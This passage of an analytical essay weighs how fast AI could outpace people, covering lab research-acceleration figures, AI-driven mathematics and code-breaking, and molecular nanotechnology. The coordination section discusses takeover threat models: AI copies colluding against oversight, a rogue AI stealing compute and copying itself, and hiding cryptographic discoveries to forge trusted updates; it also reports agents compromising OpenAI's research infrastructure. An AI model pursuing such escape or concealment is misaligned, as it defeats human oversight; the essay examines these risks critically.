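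Human labour can hold the loop back too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model and looks at research tasks that only people can do. Suppose people must still do a tenth of all tasks, while unlimited AI labour does the rest. With σ close to zero, research goes only ten times as fast as it would with people alone, which is the limit given by Amdahl's law. With σ at one half, the ceiling is a hundredfold. Raising the ceiling requires AIs that can do more of the tasks, rather than more or cheaper copies.

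*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate bottlenecks. Karnofsky's estimate uses all the computing power from a training run to run workers, leaving none for experiments. If the company divided it equally among the three uses, it would have a third as many workers. This barely weakens his basic argument, since a few hundred million AIs could earn money, recruit allies and look for security flaws without improving AI, but it gives less reason to expect their numbers to explode.

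### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AIs already do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, succeed at tasks its researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI warned that greater ability may not account for the whole rise, because researchers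 may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

OpenAI's AI agents already work more hours than its human staff. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November figure as 5.7 per researcher. People still supplied most of the direction. In the September data, high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment, but they also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights behind the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the agents were no longer doing only routine work.

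The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Dividing the $2,400 by the 5.7 workdays suggests that an agent's workday probably cost hundreds of dollars at those prices, though this is only rough because the first figure is a median and the second an average. The estimate of 6.8 million AI workers assumes about $55 per workday. If serious research takes agents that cost hundreds of dollars a day, the world could afford far fewer than 6.8 million of them.

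More AI labour has so far brought a smaller gain in the pace of research. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

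One would expect a doubling if agents did a lot of work while people and chips still set the pace. The speedup could rise further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and some of OpenAI's results have improved faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict code they have not seen before. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better human ideas could have contributed as well as AI assistance, and a sevenfold faster fall in prediction error does not mean that research is seven times as fast. Still, the trend would be hard to explain if the loop had already reached a hard limit. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other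 bottlenecks ease.

### Would the copies act together?

Hundreds of millions of AI workers could threaten humanity on this scale only if they worked together, and many companies and governments would be running their own. The balance-of-power objection is that these AIs would keep each other in check. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many AI horror stories, but replies that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, what matters is how their total number and resources compare with those of humans. But this reply assumes that the AIs would coordinate, which is the point in dispute.

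One commenter on the post argued that companies will want AI workers that serve the company, and will use other AIs to watch them. In stories of AI collusion, the AIs can often inspect each other's code and so know whom to trust. But a company has good reason to let its own inspectors examine its AI, and little reason to let a competitor's AI do so. Karnofsky had suggested in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The commenter asked whether a person could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans, and whether the overseers would be reading the mail too. In general, whatever helps AIs verify each other's intentions should also help people verify them, so oversight is probably also easier in a world where conspiracy is easy.

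Karnofsky answered that this assumed powerful techniques for making AIs do as their operators intend. He said that not everyone expects such techniques to exist, and that in the post he was asking only whether AIs could win if they were aimed at defeating humanity. The reader replied that the argument did not depend on such techniques, because the AIs would have to want to coordinate, be willing to, and be able to. On ability, at least, the reader's case is stronger. Karnofsky can assume the motive, but whether AIs can organise in secret is part of whether they could win.

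His case is stronger when the workers are all copies of one model, as in his estimate. Another reader suggested that a million copies amount to a single AI. They would have the same training and probably similar inclinations, and might not need to exchange messages if each could work out when the others would act. But each copy has its own instructions and sees only its own work, so the copies might not agree on what to do. Overseers could also test thousands of copies with the same staged temptation, and if one revealed the plan, people would have reason to suspect the rest.

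Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the AIs to rebels in a revolution or civil war, who avoid doomed attacks but quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. He also correctly predicted scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour that would not make the world stop using AI. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it restricted work on a model called Astra in August, researchers moved their computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Still, the company did notice and respond, and a conspiracy of millions of AIs would have to survive many such discoveries.

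Waiting is also risky for the AIs. Another commenter noted that while one AI waits, people keep building others, which might have different aims and strike first. Someone else thought ten weeks of preparation would be enough. The commenter doubted this because the AI would also need robots to keep its power plants and factories running once people were gone.

Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs few human-level AIs. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who can get computing power can turn one AI into many. A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit human allies and rent more machines, and from outside this might look like a trading firm. It would not have to win over any other company's AIs, but it would have to pay for or steal the computing power to run its copies.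 At $1,100 a month each, a hundred million workers would cost $110 billion a month, more than the whole industry's annual revenue in the March 2026 estimate. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, then after a year the same number of equally capable workers would cost about $8.5 billion a month.

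## Mathematics and code-breaking in 2026: research that needs only thought and computing

Mathematicians need little besides ideas and computing power, so faster thinking should speed up their research almost as much. If AI could not outpace people in mathematics, it would be unlikely to do so in fields that depend on laboratories. In 2026 it outpaced them by a wide margin, and some of the results were in cryptography, the mathematics of codes and digital signatures, where a discovery can weaken real security systems.

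### A third of the famous problems

A count of solved problems means little by itself, because mathematics has many open problems that hardly anyone has tried to solve. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which were so obscure that few people had noticed the answers were already in the literature. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) therefore ranks open problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts, using zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical research. The ranking favours problems with memorable names in large fields, but it stops AI companies from inflating their results with easy problems.

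By early December 2026, AI systems, sometimes working with people, had resolved 32 of the top 100 problems in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008. Binder also compared rates of progress further down the list:

| Rank by mentions | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Speed-up in yearly rate |
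|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

The speed-ups in the first two rows are rough because each depends on only a handful of problems. Across all 300 problems, the rate has risen about fiftyfold. The most famous problems have not taken any longer to solve than the rest. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers that many considered the most important open problem in mathematics.

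Counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, make up only a fifth of the AI results in Binder's top 300, compared with a quarter of what people resolved over the previous decade. This is evidence against some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast machine might do by trying enough candidates.

The solutions were also cheap. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. Binder estimates an average of $110, based on nine problems with usable data. Binder assumes that a person would need at least one paper's worth of work per problem, or more than four months of full-time research.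 These costs cover successful attempts only. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, Binder's figure would rise to about $1,200 per solved problem, which is still far less than four months of a mathematician's salary.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was the major exception on cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in September and proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. According to The Next Web, the agents took about 88 hours. That makes 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time human work. Some agents may have contributed nothing, but the result suggests that a hard proof can have enough separate approaches to keep many copies busy, despite Amdahl's law, which limits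 how much faster a job gets when it is divided up.

A fiftyfold speed-up may not last, because a powerful new tool quickly solves the problems within its reach, and progress could then slow until a better model arrives. People also chose the questions and supplied many of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Few mathematicians know two such distant fields well enough to make that connection, so the AI's advantage there probably came as much from breadth of knowledge as from speed.

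### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture is about whether a particular calculation has a shortcut.

A square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second has the determinant *ad* − *bc* and the permanent *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both formulas use every possible way of picking one number from each row and each column, and multiply the numbers in each selection. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the table whose rows are 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

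A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, Gaussian elimination, that takes a few thousand steps. No one has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The fastest known method takes roughly 2*ⁿ* steps for a table with *n* rows, which is about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100.

Lance Fortnow, who studies the difficulty of computations, describes the two classes of formulas in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). VP contains the formulas that a computer can evaluate using only addition and multiplication, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The determinant is in VP. VNP also contains formulas that add up exponentially many easily computed terms. The permanent is one of the hardest formulas in VNP, so if it lies outside VP, the two classes differ.

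Anthropic's proof establishes that the permanent needs at least

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

steps, for some positive constant *c*. A fixed power *nᵏ* can be written as 2^(*k* log *n*). However large *k* is, (log *n*)^(4/3) multiplied by *c* eventually overtakes *k* log *n*, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Both are far below 2*ⁿ*, so the true difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

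Researchers had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proofs do not settle that question, because a real computer can manipulate the individual digits of a number as well as add and multiply. But they surprised even specialists, as did OpenAI's proof a day later that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Aaronson (2026) admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

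### Why nobody has to wait for referees

An internal version of Claude found the argument for Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP and wrote the 70-page paper, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Human referees would quickly become the bottleneck if they had to read every such paper line by line. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls. After about four years, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct.

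Hales's team eventually settled the matter with proof-checking software in 2014. Claude produced a version for the proof checker Lean along with the paper. Lean is a programming language in which the author has to spell out every definition and step. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a single bad step makes the whole proof fail. Claude's Lean version runs to about 73,000 lines in 324 files. It would be tedious for a referee to read, but a computer can check it without anyone having to trust the author. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists a report that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its check in under 48 hours.

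Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the famous conjecture. It may only resemble the conjecture, perhaps because a definition is slightly wrong. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). An expert still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but they are usually a small part of the whole.

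Binder estimates that translating a proof into Lean costs $940 on average, compared with $110 for finding it. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, and within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Lean can check an AI's steps as it works on a problem, as well as the finished proof. The AI can submit a step, learn within moments that it fails, and try another, thousands of times, with no person involved. Developers can also use this automatic checking to train models, which may partly explain why AI has improved so quickly in mathematics.

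So far very little of this has become technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post about the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use in devices from phones to medical scanners. But even on a billion data points, the new formula reduces the number of steps by less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people, or other AIs, understand them. Until then, the thinking has produced only knowledge, and the second of the four steps requires technology or plans that work.

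### HAWK: two years of review and 60 hours of attack

Cryptography is the exception, because a mathematical discovery can break a security system without anyone building anything. In July 2026 this happened to HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A digital signature is data that proves who sent a message or a piece of software. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Such a scheme is secure as long as nobody can forge a signature or work out the secret key in a feasible time.

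Large quantum computers, if anyone manages to build them, could forge most of today's digital signatures. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asked cryptographers for additional signature schemes that would resist attacks by such machines. An international team with members at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed one of the entries, HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

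Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to break, while one with 64 bits takes about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is within reach of an organisation with enough computers. Longer keys might have restored the lost strength, but they would have reduced HAWK's performance, which was its main attraction. The designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

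The work took Claude about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Two years contain about 290 times as many hours, but this ratio exaggerates the AI's advantage because the reviewers had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do. Researchers had also broken several other candidates before HAWK during NIST's reviews, one so thoroughly that a laptop could carry out the attack in about an hour. The result is good evidence that an AI could find in days what experts had missed for two years, though it is a poor measure of exactly how much faster the AI was.

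The researcher mostly managed the project and checked calculations, and did not supply the cryptographic expertise, but the model might not have succeeded alone. Anthropic published some of the prompts from a companion project, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and Willison (2026) reproduces several. In them the researcher complains that the models tend to assume the problem is impossible and "don't try", and repeatedly tells the model to aim for something worth publishing. The AI had the skill but needed a person to keep pushing it. A rogue AI would have to persist without that push, and there is no obvious reason why a later model could not.

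Green observes that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, since anyone can run it and see whether it works, whereas a subtle speed-up to an attack that remains impossibly slow is much harder to check. In being easy to verify, a full attack resembles a mathematical proof in Lean. The researcher quickly gets a nearly certain answer with few resources, and a wrong idea wastes only computing time. Most technology is much harder to test. A new engine, for example, has to run for months before anyone knows how it wears. Even in AI research the feedback is slower and less clear, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The results of 2026 therefore show that faster thinking can make research much faster when testing an idea takes very little time or money. The fiftyfold speed-up should not be applied to fields where testing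 takes a lot of either.

### Whether faster code-breaking helps attackers or defenders

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's data, and Anthropic disclosed it before NIST could adopt a flawed standard. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the world is already replacing its old public-key systems with quantum-resistant ones, so there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at code-breaking. A weakness found before people have finished switching is much easier to fix.

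Later in the year AI found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of this cryptography. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the three agencies jointly saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is.

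The companies argue that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They reported the weaknesses they found to the government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They say NIST's new quantum-resistant standards do not share these flaws. The companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

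Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the broader case for defence in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argues that people come to trust codes that withstand attempts to break them, and that AI could help people design stronger ones. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

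She also considers a result that Anthropic published on 30 November, a new quantum attack on some lattices, the mathematical structures that many quantum-resistant schemes use. The attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems, and it does not improve known attacks by ordinary computers. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson agrees that there is no immediate threat, but warns against dismissing the finding (Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). If AI weakened the replacements as well as the old codes, defenders would have no obvious alternative.

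That possibility is hard to rule out because public-key encryption, which lets two strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, depends on problems that seem hard but have not been proved hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, considers these assumptions shaky enough that AI mathematics might break them. Proofs like VP ≠ VNP could one day reassure defenders, since they establish that a shortcut does not exist. But this one applies to the hardest tables and only to addition and multiplication, so it does not secure any code in use. In the bad case that cryptographers call Minicrypt, public-key encryption is impossible but ordinary ciphers and digital signatures still work. People would then have to exchange keys before they could communicate privately, which would make online shopping much less convenient.

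Faster research probably favours defenders in the long run, provided that some mathematical problems remain too hard to solve, but during the switch to new codes it favours whoever finds a weakness first. An attacker can use a discovery the same day, while defenders have to update a very large number of machines. New codes also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. A rogue AI would have strong reason to keep its discoveries secret, and if they let it forge digital signatures, it could pass off its own software as a trusted update, which is the danger RAND sees for robots.

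A rogue AI might not have such a discovery to itself for long. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately and published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, which suggests that models of similar ability often reach the same results at about the same time. Rivalry may explain some of this, since OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes only after hearing rumours that others had solved two problems of similar fame. An AI well ahead of every other model would have a longer head start. After a defender's AI found the same flaw, people would still have to replace the code, which even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to take them until 2027.

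## Molecular machines designed by simulation

Most technology is harder to test than an attack on a code, and thinking can replace testing only where calculation predicts how matter will behave. Molecule-sized machines look promising here because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms. Molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines by placing individual atoms or molecules, has become the best-known example of an overwhelming technology that an AI might invent.

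### What Yudkowsky's scenario assumes

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky sketches how a superintelligence might kill everyone. As in the escape in his story about the alien message, unsuspecting people first help make molecular machines, which then build better ones. The better machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world unnoticed, and all strike at once. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find a method at least as good.

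The plan depends on several assumptions. Self-copying machines of this kind have to be possible, and the AI has to be able to design them from existing data with hardly any experiments. The people who help must not become suspicious. The crude machines must be able to build the advanced ones, which then have to spread across the planet and act together before anyone works out what is happening. Most of the dispute is about whether the AI could do the design work without experiments.

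A machine that could copy itself would turn one laboratory success into a decisive advantage. One a thousandth of a millimetre wide weighs about a trillionth of a gram. After 90 doublings, the copies would weigh about a billion tonnes. That would take three months at one doubling a day, or less than four days at one an hour.

### Algae, ribosomes and the limits of evolution

The argument that such machines could exist starts with biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Algae, like all cells, contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Proteins can in turn produce materials that are not protein, such as bone and wood.

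Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that evolution has explored only part of what is possible, because it rarely makes several changes at once. Suppose an improvement requires five genes together, and each gene occurs in one animal in ten. Only one animal in 100,000 has all five, so natural selection can almost never favor the combination. In giraffes, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs down the neck and back up. Giraffes inherited this layout from fish, and correcting it would take several simultaneous changes. Evolution also works mainly with proteins, which are easy to modify a little at a time, partly because the forces that hold their folded shapes together are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

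In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler worked out what stronger materials might allow. He proposed mechanosynthesis, which uses mechanical force to bring reactive molecules together exactly where they should bond. In ordinary chemistry, they collide at random. He calculated that machines using this method could build factories that double in number every hour. Robert Freitas, who built on this work, estimated in 1998 that an artificial red blood cell made of diamond or a similar material could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural cells of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might fail, but use it to show how far biology is from the physical limits.

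Algae show that tiny self-copying factories can exist, but not that a machine could combine an alga's independence with the strength of diamond. They are also poor evidence that anyone could design such a machine without testing it, since evolution produced algae by testing changes on living cells for billions of years. Limited light and nutrients, along with organisms that eat algae, have kept them from burying the planet. Harder materials might protect a machine from predators but not from shortages.

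Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a technology can be physically possible and still be beyond the first AIs smarter than people. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop molecular machines, because they think the problem mostly requires thought and do not expect the testing to take long.

### What it costs to calculate the behaviour of matter

titotal, who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, simulates materials professionally and disagrees with this guess. An AI can look up the laws of physics, but it still has to calculate what they imply, and its computing power is limited.

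The central law is the equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. Every electron affects every other, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. An exact description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. If each electron can be at any of *K* points along each of three dimensions, then *N* electrons have

*K*^(3*N*)

arrangements. titotal's example is salt, which has 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom. With ten points per dimension, the description takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers duplicate each other, but more than 10⁵⁰ would remain.

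Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), tracks only the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes a thousand numbers on the same grid. DFT is exact in principle, but the exact form of one ingredient, the exchange–correlation functional, is unknown, so every practical calculation approximates it. This functional accounts for the subtler ways electrons influence each other.

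The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as evenly spread, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The computing time of GW, a more accurate method, grows with the fourth power. titotal compares them by supposing that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons and 100 minutes for the same calculation with GW.

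| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A thousand times more computing power would let LDA handle systems only ten times larger in the same time, because its computing time grows with the cube of system size. GW could handle systems only about 5.6 times larger, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of system size.

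A ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms. If each contributes about three outer electrons, an LDA calculation for a single fixed arrangement of the atoms would take titotal's computer about 50,000 years, and a computer a thousand times as powerful about 50 years. Simulations of moving molecules typically advance by about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so one millisecond of movement takes 500 billion steps.

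The answers can also be badly wrong. A material's band gap, a range of energies its electrons cannot have, determines the colour of an LED and whether a transistor works. LDA often underestimates it by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, even the full version of GW was off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. As of 2023, titotal knew of no method that could guarantee an error below 1% for any given material.

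These figures rule out an exact calculation of an entire nanomachine, but a designer would not need one. Chemists routinely apply quantum mechanics only to the few atoms whose bonds form or break, and use methods that need much less computation for the rest. A designer can also choose molecules whose behavior is easy to calculate, and can leave room for error. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* made this point, quoting Drexler's remark that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel from the laws of physics. Engineers pull a sample until it breaks, then add a safety margin.

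Drexler's engineers can test samples until they break. The post compares nanomachines with electronic products, which often work the first time because engineers assemble them from chips whose behaviour they know thoroughly. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. A safety margin is useful only if the designer knows roughly how large the error could be, which is hard to know for an untested kind of part.

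### AlphaFold and learned chemistry

An AI might avoid much of the calculation by learning from examples. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of most proteins it was tested on with high accuracy, without simulating the folding. Critics had once told Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds, because the process involves so many weak forces in delicate balance. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve special cases, using proteins chosen to be predictable. Replying to the 2023 post, he wrote that its style of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold.

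AlphaFold is good evidence that a problem can be solved in practice even when an exact calculation is infeasible. It is weaker evidence that an AI could succeed without experiments, because AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. No such archive exists for molecular machines that nobody has built.

Another reader objected that AlphaFold 2 made more errors on some kinds of protein and revealed little about how proteins interact. AlphaFold 3 partly filled that gap in 2024 by predicting how proteins bind to each other and to other molecules. Researchers now also use AI to design new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Protein designers still usually make a batch of candidates and test which ones work. AI has made the candidates much better, but a protein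 that binds to its target is still much simpler than a machine that copies itself.

Learned models have also improved DFT. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that approximates the unknown exchange–correlation functional. Greater accuracy used to require methods whose compute requirements grew with at least the fourth power of the number of electrons. Skala is more accurate than the leading methods of that kind across a wide range of chemistry, and its compute requirements still grow only with the cube.

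Skala learned mostly from about 400,000 energy differences calculated with slower, more accurate methods, whereas AlphaFold depended on laboratory measurements. This matters because an AI could produce more such calculations without a laboratory, and Luise and colleagues find that Skala keeps improving as they add more. The slower methods are practical only for fairly small molecules, so Skala has to extrapolate from those to larger ones.

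Skala's error on a standard set of chemical problems is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). This is a weighted score, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1 kcal/mol error that chemists consider small enough to predict experiments reliably. At room temperature, even a 1 kcal/mol error in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed about fivefold, and a 3 kcal/mol error changes it more than a hundredfold.

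Skala does not yet learn the weak long-range attractions between molecules, so its developers add a fixed correction for them. These attractions help proteins keep their shape and could make the parts of a tiny machine stick together. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) notes that Skala's training data mainly describe molecules in their lowest-energy state, so it is unclear how well Skala handles the higher-energy states involved in absorbing light. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) still describes the exchange–correlation functional as "the principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations. "Uncontrolled" means that nobody can say in advance how large the error will be, which a designer would need to know to skip testing.

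### Building with single atoms

titotal's 2023 history of attempts to build with diamond gives an idea of what theory can miss. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its publications were almost all theoretical. One group of them concerned a tool for setting down a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small cannot grip and release its cargo. It has to bond to the carbon, let the carbon bond to the surface, and then pull away so that the right bond breaks. In one set of simulations, the best version of the tool failed four times out of five. A later and more elaborate simulation had it succeeding every time.

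Experiments never settled which simulation was right. The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurry images of its surface. Diamond is so hard that it easily damages the microscope's fine tip, and the team had to move the tip to a metal sample and back to restore it. Calculations about the tool's chemistry did not predict this problem because they did not model the microscope. The team then managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch on silicon instead.

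titotal judged the field to be fairly dead and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been much too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

Research has since picked up again. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed 18 carbon atoms on silicon in the shape of an X and built chains of four carbon atoms. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. They first strip hydrogen from two chosen spots on the silicon to make them reactive. They then line up a molecule that carries two carbon atoms and bring it closer in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each step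 they take an image to see whether the carbon has moved across. The process takes place in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero.

Each kind of step succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. One pattern of eight carbon atoms takes four steps, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. A gear of the kind Drexler explored has about 3,500 atoms. At two atoms per step, it would take about 1,750 steps, and each would have to succeed 99.96% of the time for a 50% chance of a flawless gear. Error correction would lower the required success rate, and the company has made a start on it by removing a stray silicon atom.

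The company's other paper that year, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), contains evidence for both sides of the dispute about simulation. The team used the same tool on bare silicon. The tool leaves its carbon behind if its bond to the carbon breaks before the new bond between carbon and silicon does. The calculated strengths of the two bonds differ by only about 0.7 kcal/mol, so even a method accurate to 1 kcal/mol could not reliably predict which would break. The tool left its carbon in 107 of 197 tries, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom. On the hydrogen-covered surface that Cowie and colleagues prepared, the tool worked 93% of the time, although the calculated strengths were again nearly equal.

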